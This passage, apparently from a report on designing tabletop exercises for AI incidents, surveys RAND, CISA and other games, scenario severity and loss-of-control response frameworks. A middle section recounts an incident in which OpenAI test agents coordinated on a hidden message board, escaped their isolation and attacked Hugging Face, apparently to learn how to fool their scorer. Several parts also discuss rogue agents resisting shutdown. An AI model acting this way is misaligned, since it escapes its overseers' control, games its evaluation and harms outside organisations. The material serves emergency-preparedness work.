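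The finding that attribution is slow has a similar limit. Seven groups found it hard to identify the attacker from the information RAND chose to give them. That is a good reason to practise deciding without knowing who attacked, but it doesn't show how many days intelligence agencies would really need to find out. The games can supply evidence about human reasoning, and Girven, who co-wrote the Societal Warfare report, describes the series as a growing body of such evidence.

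### What changes with the scenario

RAND's other scenarios help to show which themes depend on the script. In Cyber Surprise, a new Chinese AI system starts closing off American access to Chinese networks, and cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone companies. Attribution was a problem here, as it was in Robot Insurgency. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that many participants in the scenario's six sessions favoured aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging the Chinese system, even though the evidence against China was inconclusive. But RAND wrote an uncertain culprit into both scenarios, so the importance of attribution in them is unsurprising.

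Participants discussed different issues when the exercise opened differently. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Participants' advice depended on questions such as whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The capability they wanted most was better biological surveillance and early warning. The needs identified in an exercise therefore depend partly on the issues its scenario raises.

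The format also works outside Washington. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis where criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, an invented government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks.

### Stages, cards, rivals and the group's own answers

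In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour exercise built around a prepared incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA describes the exercise as the federal government's first with the private sector on AI security incidents.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* sets out what the agency wanted to learn, including how companies would handle a multistage AI incident and what information they and the government could share. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The exact damage matters little for questions like these. An incident only has to be serious enough for a company to consider calling CISA, and the draft playbook gives participants something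 specific to criticise.

Hogan and Brennen describe HAIWIRE, an open-source tabletop exercise about AI incidents in which participants draw an incident at random, then a series of random injects, and respond to each. A small group needs twenty minutes or more. The random draw stops a facilitator from steering play towards a favourite story, although someone still has to write the incidents and injects beforehand. A random inject may also contradict what the group has just done. If participants have suspended the hospitals' ordering agents and then draw an inject in which the agents alter more orders, the facilitator has to explain how that happened or draw again.

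Other players can also produce consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington that opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. The organisers later added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed AGI. Some participants played American agencies and others played foreign actors, including China. A person playing a government can react fairly credibly to an unscripted move because governments have a long record of behaviour in crises, which rogue AI agents lack.

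The workshop described in *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) let participants write much of the scenario. Violet teaming combines looking for ways to attack a system (red teaming) with looking for ways to protect it (blue teaming), and also considers the policies and institutions around the technology. The workshop was about technology for detecting pathogens in people and the environment. Its method could suit an incident exercise, though the workshop wasn't one.

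Groups of four or five experts worked through three sessions of about an hour each. They first acted as advisers to the Department of Defense and proposed an AI capability that would improve detection. They then played well-resourced attackers and decided whether that capability would help them. Finally, they acted as government programme managers and planned how to introduce it while dealing with the weaknesses they had found. Each group's answer in one session became its starting point for the next.

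Batalis and colleagues kept the scenarios open to gather a wide range of ideas rather than to measure risk. By the second session, however, each group had a specific technology to attack, which also helped. Public debate at the time often focused on AI tools that might help someone design a more dangerous pathogen, but the groups found that the capabilities they had proposed would only complicate such an attack. They thought it more realistic that attackers would corrupt the system's data or set off false alarms to distract from a real attack.

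A group given an open brief can spend half of its hour debating what to focus on, which leaves less time to work out an idea. Designers can limit the lost time by starting with a broad question and making each later round more specific, as the workshop did.

| Design | Fixed before play | Left open | What produces the next development |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's "Day After" games | Roles and both turns of the crisis | The advice to the president | The prepared second turn |
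| CISA's exercises | A multistage incident and, the second time, a draft playbook | How companies and agencies respond and share information | The next stage of the incident |
| HAIWIRE | A collection of incidents and injects | Which ones appear, and how the group responds | A random draw |
| The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation | An ambiguous opening and some later developments | What each agency and government does | The organisers and the other players |
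| The violet teaming workshop | Roles, tasks and the order of the sessions | The technology, its misuse and the safeguards | The group's previous answer |

### Ruling on a move

In most of these designs, the group's decisions have little effect on the next piece of news. A designer who wants decisions to matter needs a way to adjudicate their consequences. For example, if participants at hour 31 of the hospital exercise ask the wholesalers to ignore the agents' orders and accept only telephone orders, someone must decide how many wards get their medicines.

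The quickest method is for the facilitator to announce a result, for example that two-thirds of the wholesalers comply. This keeps the exercise moving, but nobody can tell what the figure is based on.

In a matrix game, as Hogan and Brennen describe it, adjudication consists of listing reasons why a move would or would not achieve its goal. One participant might argue that the wholesalers will cooperate because one of them raised the alarm. Another might object that pharmacists and agents order through the same accounts, so the wholesalers can't tell which orders to ignore, and that their telephone lines can't handle 200 hospitals. The facilitator can then decide the result or set odds and roll dice. Either way, the notetaker has a list of reasons that someone can later check with a real wholesaler.

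Having a wholesaler in the room is better still, because they can judge this part of the response from experience, much as utility operators did for the ShakeOut earthquake. The facilitator then has to guess only what the AI agents do. If the group can't agree even on a rough answer, the facilitator can have it plan for both success and failure. That takes longer, but it avoids basing the rest of the exercise on a guess.

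### Language models as players and adjudicators

Hogan and Brennen, of the research group IQT Labs, built Snow Globe, a program in which language models can fill any role in a qualitative game. One model moderates, and others are players, each with a written persona such as lawyer or data scientist. A team leader can combine several players' answers into one. A person can take over any of these roles through a web page.

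To adjudicate, the program gives the moderator model the players' plans and tells it to turn them into a coherent account of the next month. At first these accounts left out events that no player had planned, such as riots. Hogan and Brennen fixed this by adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction. The model sometimes repeated itself from one move to the next, or invented plans that the players hadn't made. Hogan and Brennen argue that some invention is necessary, because a model that never made anything up couldn't describe an imaginary crisis.

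The program can play HAIWIRE in less than a minute on a consumer graphics processor, with one model standing in for the whole group. Such speed allows many repetitions. In one test, the leaders of two invented countries disputed a province. A "dove" had instructions to avoid war at all costs, while a "hawk" was to pursue its country's interests even if that meant starting a war. Hogan and Brennen ran each combination 20 times:

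| Leaders | Runs that ended in armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| A dove and a hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The model clearly responded to the personas, since two hawks fought far more often than the other pairs. The difference between the pair that fought once and the pair that fought four times is weaker evidence. If those two pairs were equally likely to fight, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a third of the time. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw probabilities. Fighting more often when its instructions permit war shows that the model follows instructions, which is useful to know but is little evidence of how real leaders would act. More runs would make the percentages more precise but would not make the model simulate politics more accurately.

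A language model playing the rogue agents in an AI incident would respond quickly and might surprise the participants, but it would have the same problem. Its written descriptions of what an agent would do are weak evidence of what a different model would do with real access to hospital systems.

Later uses have kept people involved. By the end of 2025, six human players had tried Snow Globe alongside AI agents that were each set up to imitate a particular temperament. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from its games about economic disruption, then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. In an exercise, a facilitator could use a model cautiously by having it draft five possible results of a decision, then choosing one with the help of someone who knows the affected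 service. The facilitator would still be responsible for the choice, and the other four drafts would show what else might have happened.

### Whose beliefs produced the result

Whoever adjudicates can make a personal opinion look like a finding. Suppose a plan for the hospitals works only if the supplier responds, the wholesalers comply and the pharmacists reorder in time. A facilitator who gives each step an 80 per cent chance will let the plan succeed about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). One who gives each step a 50 per cent chance will let it succeed about one time in eight. After several games, the first might report that existing arrangements cope fairly well and the second that they are badly inadequate, even if their participants made identical decisions.

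*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, played over four years. It reports that races to develop AI were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. Patterns that recur over 43 games are unlikely to be peculiar to one group of players, but the evidence comes from the experiences of the facilitators who oversaw the games, so any beliefs they shared could have affected both the play and their account of it.

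To see how much outcomes depend on the adjudicator, designers can have two facilitators rule separately on the same written decision. If they disagree, the after-action report should include both rulings. The report should also separate what participants did from what the adjudicator said would follow. "All four groups asked for a way to shut down robots" is an observation, while "the shutdown failed" is the adjudicator's ruling. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) uses the phrase "initial observations" in its title and presents its results from a game called Breakwater as observations and hypotheses, which is the right level of confidence for early plays.

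### Comparing one game with another

Even games that use the same script can differ a good deal. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, the mix of participants changed almost completely:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US officials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

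Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. Such revisions usually improve an exercise, but they make its runs harder to compare. If the officials in the fourth run had wanted something that the junior analysts in the third had not, the cause could have been their experience or the revised wording. RAND has revised exercises between runs for decades. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) bases its analysis on an exercise that went through six versions in the first half of 1995.

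The small number of games also makes it hard to tell how common a concern is. Participants in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted the ability to shut down infected systems selectively, but a concern that comes up in only 47 per cent of such games has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in all four. A concern that comes up in 65 per cent of games has about the same chance of appearing in seven out of seven. These calculations assume that the groups are independent, but RAND recruited some participants on the recommendation of people it had already invited.

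Adding up games across reports could also count some of them more than once. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and the report on economic disruption each cover 26 games, and some may be the same games because both reports include the Business and Civil Society scenario. The 17 games in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* could overlap with these as well.

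Standard note templates, as in the Societal Warfare games, make it easier to count how often a theme arises. Smith and colleagues also plan a stronger test, in which later groups would face the same crisis with one improvement, such as the ability to identify the attacker quickly. If those groups made better use of their time, that would suggest the improvement is worth investing in. For a fair comparison, RAND would need to keep everything else the same and randomly assign people to the two versions. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they need many more runs of a scenario before they can judge which policies are best.

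### When participants reject the premise

A participant who thinks an AI system could never take over a factory may spend the exercise explaining why. This is a particular risk in scenarios about AGI, since experts disagree on what the term means and whether such a system will exist.

Several of the designs already reduce the risk. RAND sets its games in the near future and leaves the world otherwise unchanged, so participants have fewer assumptions to question, and an expert answers their questions before the discussion starts. The first turn of Robot Insurgency presents failed infrastructure and an unknown attacker, which even a sceptic about rogue AI has to deal with, and only the second turn reveals the agents. The Institute for Security and Technology gave participants ambiguous intelligence and asked them to assess it, so an official who suspects that no loss of control has occurred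 can argue for that view in character.

Another remedy is to let participants conclude that attackers would not want a capability. In the violet teaming workshop, groups had to decide whether the new capability was worth acquiring for their imaginary attackers. Groups that found it wouldn't help the attackers make a pathogen had still completed the task, and their reasons pointed to more realistic threats. If the scenario had stated that attackers had used the capability to build a weapon, the same experts would probably have objected that this made no sense.

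Some objections should change the scenario. If a hospital pharmacist points out that the ordering agents can't cancel controlled drugs without a signature, the facilitator should correct the script before the next run. During play, the facilitator can write the objection down, ask the group to accept the premise for the next half hour, and return to the objection at the end. Batalis and colleagues held a short debrief after each session, partly to gather feedback on problems with the scenario while people still remembered them.

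Designers still choose the opening events, even when they leave many of the consequences to be decided during play. Smith and colleagues emphasised loss of control because people often describe its potential harm as very large, although it is unclear what form that harm would take. They also chose the 26 deaths and the worldwide spread of the agents within a week. Many participants concluded that current capabilities would be insufficient against such an attack. They might have been more confident if the agents had reached only three factories.

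## How severe an AI scenario should be

Designers disagree about whether a scenario should be as severe as RAND's, in which AI agents spread worldwide within a week, or closer to an incident at three factories. The ShakeOut team deliberately chose a scenario less severe than the worst case, while Mengesha and colleagues favour the more severe scenario when several would fit.

### Why some designers stop short of the worst case

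Kenneth Hudnut, who coordinated the design of the ShakeOut earthquake, told the Associated Press, "We didn't want to stretch credibility" (The Washington Times, 2008). His team wanted an earthquake with major consequences, but nothing like *10.5*, a television series about an apocalyptic earthquake on the West Coast.

Lucile Jones, ShakeOut's chief scientist, worried more about frightening people. She told The Seattle Times (2018) that it was a mistake to think that scaring people makes them act, because "they just want to hide from it". When Los Angeles was considering stricter rules for dangerous buildings, she and her colleagues mainly made arguments about money. According to GeekWire, she said this kept people away from the fear that makes them avoid the subject. The city adopted the rules, which fits her view. But its mayor had also pushed for them, and campaigners had held many meetings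 with building owners and others, so it's hard to tell how much the calmer tone contributed.

The other argument for moderation is that a drill teaches little if the participants cannot affect the outcome. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and thinks governments need response plans only for the first kind. If control could not be regained, only earlier prevention would have helped, so a crisis team rehearsing such an incident would have nothing to decide.

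A scenario can stop short of the worst case and still include problems that have no solution. Keith Porter (2008) notes in *STRUCTURE* magazine that ShakeOut leaves out the Santa Ana winds, which would make the situation much worse. Even so, the scenario has more large fires than the region's fire engines can handle. Dennis Mileti, who co-wrote the scenario, told Government Technology that for fires on this scale "there may not be an answer". Fire chiefs can still learn from such a problem, because they have to choose which fires to leave burning.

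### What a moderate scenario can miss

The ShakeOut team wanted Californians to stop treating Northridge as a guide to the next earthquake, but people can treat a moderate scenario as the worst that could happen in the same way. Preparations that work well up to an assumed maximum can fail badly beyond it. Jones told The Seattle Times that the 2011 earthquake in Japan killed about 150 people and the tsunami that followed killed about 18,000. She said the tsunami was about three times bigger than anyone had thought possible, and that a normal one would have killed very few.

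Some decisions also arise only in extreme incidents. At the top of Gruetzemacher's scale, a government shuts down power and production to stop an AI system that is close to disempowering humanity. The shutdown would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Leaders would need to be very sure of the threat before ordering it, and they might not have time to become sure. If the shutdown worked, they would have to confirm that the AI system was gone before reconnecting anything, because a surviving copy could start again. Participants would not practise either decision in an exercise about an agent that its developer can switch off.

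*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government plan for both plausible threats and worst cases, and hold regular drills. One of its scenarios ends with an AI system escaping human control, but it begins much earlier, inside a company where the new model is speeding up AI research tenfold and a few alarmed employees don't know whom in government to contact. An official who played this scenario from the beginning would have plenty to do. The objection that participants can do nothing in such a severe scenario therefore applies mainly to exercises that open after control has been lost.

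A last argument for extreme scenarios is that rare disasters may cause most of the harm in the long run, even though most incidents are small. Whether they do depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger.

### The missing curve

Researchers can estimate how likely and how damaging an earthquake would be. In 2008 the USGS estimated a 46 per cent chance that California would have an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or more within 30 years. Scientific American's *Easing Jitters when Buildings Rumble* describes a study of the Puente Hills fault, which runs under Los Angeles. An earthquake there of about magnitude 7.5 could cost $250 billion and kill several thousand people, both more than in the ShakeOut scenario.

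The ShakeOut earthquake still accounts for far more expected loss than the Puente Hills earthquake. At $213 billion every 150 years, it costs about $1.4 billion a year on average. If the Puente Hills earthquake came every 2,000 years, in line with the long gaps that Jones and colleagues give for the region's other dangerous faults, it would cost $125 million a year, less than a tenth as much. The ShakeOut team could therefore leave out the worse earthquake and estimate roughly how much expected loss the scenario would miss.

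Nobody can do this calculation for AI. The invented figures below show how much depends on it. Both cases assume a $1 billion AI incident every five years. Incidents ten times as costly are 5 times rarer in the first case and 20 times rarer in the second.

| Cost of the incident | How often, if each step is 5 times rarer | Expected yearly loss | How often, if each step is 20 times rarer | Expected yearly loss |
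|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Every 5 years | $200 million | Every 5 years | $200 million |
| $10 billion | Every 25 years | $400 million | Every 100 years | $100 million |
| $100 billion | Every 125 years | $800 million | Every 2,000 years | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | Every 625 years | $1.6 billion | Every 40,000 years | $25 million |

In the 5-times case, the trillion-dollar incident makes up more than half of the expected loss, so an exercise programme that ignored it would be hard to defend. In the 20-times case, it makes up about 7 per cent. The turning point is 10 times, where every row contributes equally to the expected loss.

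Waiting for evidence won't help much. If $10 billion incidents came every 25 years on average, the chance of a decade without one would be about 67 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent if they came every 100 years. A quiet decade would only slightly favour the longer interval, and by then the AI systems would be different.

A designer who calls an AI scenario "moderate" means only that worse ones are imaginable, whereas the ShakeOut team could name the worse earthquakes and estimate how rare they are.

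### ShakeOut's criteria applied to AI

An AI scenario can meet some of ShakeOut's three criteria, which were plausibility, size and likelihood.

In *Imagining the Impacts of Big Disasters*, Jones offers a useful test of whether a scenario is plausible, which is that no scientist would be surprised if it happened. A scenario in which AI agents break out of a test and attack another company passes, because this happened in July 2026. One in which agents take over the world's factories fails, because many specialists would be very surprised. Wasil and colleagues list five assumptions behind their scenarios, for example that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about these assumptions, but argue that the government should prepare anyway, because agreement may not come until an emergency is dangerously close. Preparing on that basis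 is sensible, but it means using a lower standard of plausibility than Jones's.

An AI scenario can easily meet the size criterion, because its designers decide how much harm the incident does, so meeting it proves very little. The ShakeOut team, by contrast, chose an earthquake and then had to accept most of the damage that followed from it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum that designers can use. It defines an AI catastrophe as one on the scale of a major natural disaster, meaning at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The 26 deaths that open RAND's Robot Insurgency are close to that minimum, and ShakeOut is far above it.

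Designers can't rely on likelihood to decide how severe a scenario should be, because AI incidents have no known average interval, as ruptures of the San Andreas Fault do. The insiders who told Curi to expect a major event within six to twelve months may be right, but that is their opinion, and a sceptic can hold a different one. Designers therefore have no good reply to the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched, so many of them look for a precedent.

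### Starting from the Hugging Face incident

When the frequency of an incident is unknown, the main alternative is to take a recorded incident and change one or two parameters. Nobody can call the starting point impossible, and participants may remember it from the news. The best-documented incident to start from is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

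According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

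For an exercise designer, the dates are at least as useful as the number of agents:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; the security team fixes some weaknesses and rebuilds the affected system, and testing resumes |
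| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | The main attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the main attack began and three days after Hugging Face had gone public. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also reached other companies' systems.

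The known harm was modest. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected. In response, OpenAI stopped the test runs, locked away the main model involved and delayed some training. It also now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

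The events of early July would make a good exercise without added severity or invented casualties. A security team is dealing with an outage, and colleagues elsewhere in the company have seen agents passing messages, but the people in charge of the response don't know what that activity means. A group could spend an hour discussing whether to restart the tests.

### Changing one parameter at a time

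A designer who wants a more serious incident has to go beyond recorded incidents at some point. The table lists four possible changes and the assumptions each one requires.

| Change to the incident | What the designer now has to assume |
|---|---|
| The alert comes on day 2 instead of day 8 | That staff would understand it and stop the right test runs |
| The agents attack a medicine wholesaler instead of Hugging Face | That they would have a reason to, and how much damage they would do |
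| The agents belong to a product already in use | That they would behave this way with the normal safeguards on |
| Ten times as many agents take part | How much more a larger group can achieve |

The timing of the alert is the easiest part of the scenario to change, because there is some evidence for it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Still, a designer can justify running the exercise once with an early warning and once with a late one.

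If the designer changes the target, they have to invent more of the scenario. The agents went to Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues about their test there, and a medicine wholesaler would have had none. The designer would need to give them another reason to target the wholesaler, perhaps a purchasing task that they can't complete honestly. The scenario would then have a new motive, victim and kind of harm, and the original incident would support only the idea that many agents can work together unnoticed.

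The effect of multiplying the number of agents is hard to predict. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The agents also got in each other's way. Ten times as many might do far more than ten times the damage, or might mostly produce confusion. The real volume of 70,000 messages was already too much for a crisis team to follow. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 194 hours to read them all.

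### How far to trust the record

Incidents differ in their parameters, including how long they take to come to light. In a case similar to OpenAI's, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. If the first breach was in April, at least three months passed before the public heard of it. OpenAI's disclosure came ten days after the main attack began. The TechRadar article gives an example of an incident that went undetected for 72 days. These cases are few and vary widely, so a designer can find a precedent for almost any delay.

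The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during tests. OpenAI found that using its public chatbot's instructions and software in the same test could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The July incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents in a hospital or a bank would do something similar. It is better evidence of what agents can do without safeguards, and some organisations will probably run agents that way.

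The public record also depends on what companies choose to release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official scope as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say they made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

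The larger problem for a designer is the limited scope of the independent findings. They cover how the agents behaved, but not the earlier activity during training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans for preventing a repeat. Exercise participants mostly play the people who detect an incident and respond to it, and for those parts of the story the public has to rely largely on OpenAI. OpenAI's account has also changed over time. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. He thinks such corrections are healthy if the company dates them, and a scenario based on an incident should carry a date for the same reason.

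According to The Decoder, METR has called for broader investigations and wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances. A designer who changes a scenario's parameter is guessing at the answer. If investigators reran agents with a different target or a more harmful option, designers could replace some of their guesses with results.

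New models may also make the record obsolete. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the one in July, which one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called a major warning shot that might be the last. But OpenAI also expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to be about as capable soon. A similar incident may therefore remain realistic at organisations with weaker controls after it no longer is at OpenAI.

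Using the latest incident as a guide carries a more basic risk. Californians who judged future earthquakes by Northridge also relied on a real event, but the ShakeOut team could correct them with a much longer record. Designers of AI exercises have no such record, so if every exercise begins with the Hugging Face incident, participants may come to expect incidents that end within two weeks and harm hardly anyone.

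### How response plans grade severity

Gruetzemacher describes two frameworks for responding to AI emergencies that RAND researchers published in 2025. Somani and colleagues emphasise organisational readiness and coordination among the many parties involved. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and concentrate on the institutions and governance it requires. These subjects help a designer decide whom to invite, but not how many people an incident should harm.

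Gruetzemacher grades incidents into three classes by the response each would justify. He also distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental ones, in which systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely.

| Class | What the incident justifies | If an AI system is resisting | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
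| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing the national network |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries |

By this scale, the Hugging Face incident was probably Class 0, since OpenAI ended it by stopping its own test runs. It may not qualify at all, because Gruetzemacher covers only incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The best-documented AI incident is therefore at or below the bottom of a scale meant for catastrophes, so a designer who wants a Class 1 scenario has to invent most of it. Gruetzemacher also suspects that the required response jumps sharply once an incident outgrows one data centre, because such an incident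 probably involves many copies or many agents.

The classes are based on the response an incident deserves, which is a drawback in exercises because participants are often supposed to work out that response. If the facilitator announces a Class 1 incident, the group already knows that it should restrict infrastructure.

Gruetzemacher's scenario grids avoid this by describing the incident itself. For adversarial incidents, one axis is how capable the AI system is and the other is how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. The mildest corner is a "nuisance rogue", a system that resists shutdown but is easy to contain. Making it more capable produces a newly escaped system that still depends on a few computers responders can find. If the designer instead spreads it more widely, it becomes a swarm of simple agents copying themselves across consumer devices. Both are worse than the nuisance,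 but responders have to act quickly to stop the escaped system, while removing the swarm takes a long clean-up involving thousands of device owners. A designer who only asked for "a more severe version" could miss that difference.

Zhang and colleagues report that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. That September, a Chinese standards committee issued more detailed guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

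China's national plan lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes, so officials can use the same planning system for both, but they have less data on AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues note that current Chinese measures mainly address harmful content and security problems, with less attention to catastrophe. An AI exercise at the highest of the four levels may therefore still be far milder than the other disasters in the plan.

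### What would settle the dispute

Organisers could test part of this disagreement by having each group play a moderate and an extreme version of the same incident. The two versions would have the same roles, opening and decision points, and differ only in the extent of the harm. Half of the groups should play the extreme version first, because people usually think of more ideas the second time, whatever the scenario.

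The two sides predict different results. If extreme scenarios make people dismissive or helpless, groups should spend longer disputing the premise and propose fewer feasible actions in the extreme version than in the moderate one. If extreme scenarios reveal hidden needs, groups should ask for capabilities they never mentioned in the moderate version. A few weeks later, organisers could check for a ceiling effect by asking people who played only one version how large an incident their organisation should plan for.

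Even a small study could detect a strong effect. If severity made no difference, at least 9 of 10 groups would argue about the premise for longer in the extreme version only about 1 per cent of the time. Both predictions could be right, in which case organisers might use the moderate version for practice and the extreme one for deciding what to buy or build. If the decisions were the same in both versions, the group could use the one that people find easier to believe.

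This experiment would show how severity affects participants, but not how much of the expected harm comes from extreme incidents. Estimating that requires a long record of incidents with consistent measures of size, which new reporting rules may start to provide. Zhang and colleagues list several deadlines. The European Union's voluntary code for AI developers allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The deadlines depend on different kinds of harm, so regulators couldn't simply combine the reports into one curve. They would also need each company to record the same few facts, such as how many organisations the incident affected and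 how long it went unnoticed.

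## An AI incident scenario built step by step

A team can also start from a decision it wants people to practise, and invent only as much of an incident as that decision needs. Suppose a company sells AI agents to 400 organisations, including town councils, clinics and small firms. The agents keep payment details, appointments and other records up to date. One night they begin changing these records without instructions. Nobody dies and the losses are in the millions of dollars, so the scenario is well below the worst case. Its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

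### The decisions to test

Participants have to decide when the supplier must suspend the service and which public authority leads the response. Suspending the service stops further changes, but clients the agent is still serving properly lose it too. Choosing the lead authority is hard because several have a claim. The cybersecurity agency would expect to lead if criminals were behind the changes, and the health regulator would expect to lead if clinics were losing appointments. A neighbouring country's agency would want a say in decisions about clients there.

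The designers should note what a good answer would contain before they write anything else. For the suspension, the group should name who can order it, what evidence that person needs, and the latest hour at which it would still help. For the leadership question, the group should agree on one authority and on when to involve the neighbouring country.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers eight criteria for judging whether an incident needs an international response. It does not specify which institution should do what, so the group has to decide who leads.

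*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises decision makers to define in advance which harms they would accept and which emergency powers they would use if the harms went further. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that complete improvisation would probably be too slow in an AI crisis. Its argument is about international emergencies, such as the use of AI-enabled biological weapons, but it also applies here because the supplier will have only about seven hours.

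### The parameters and their basis

Each parameter gets one of three labels, so a critic knows how to challenge it. "Source" means someone has published the value or rule. "Experts" means people who run such systems should judge it. "Stipulated" means the designers simply chose it.

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 300 in the supplier's country, 100 in a neighbouring one | Stipulated |
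| Start | 10 p.m. on a Tuesday | Stipulated |
| Clients affected at the start | 5, one of them abroad | Stipulated |
| Pattern of spread | Repeated doubling | Source, by analogy with epidemics |
| Doubling time | 3 hours, with 6 and 1.5 as alternatives | Stipulated |
| Delay before detection | 12 hours | Stipulated |
| Time to repair a client's records | 3 days | Experts |
| Loss to an affected client | $50,000 a day | Experts |
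| Cost of a suspension to any other client | $10,000 a day for 3 days | Experts |
| Authority's power to order a suspension | Unclear | Stipulated, until a lawyer checks the law |
| Criteria for involving other countries | Those of Gomez and colleagues | Source |

The three values marked "Experts" are placeholders for now, because no panel has judged them. A real team would ask the clients' finance and IT staff, who know how long they took to restore records the last time something went wrong.

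### From 5 clients to 80

The rule of spread has one unknown, the doubling time *d*, in hours:

clients affected = 5 × 2^(hours since the start ÷ d), up to a maximum of 400

| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 hours | Clients affected at detection | When the agents reach all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
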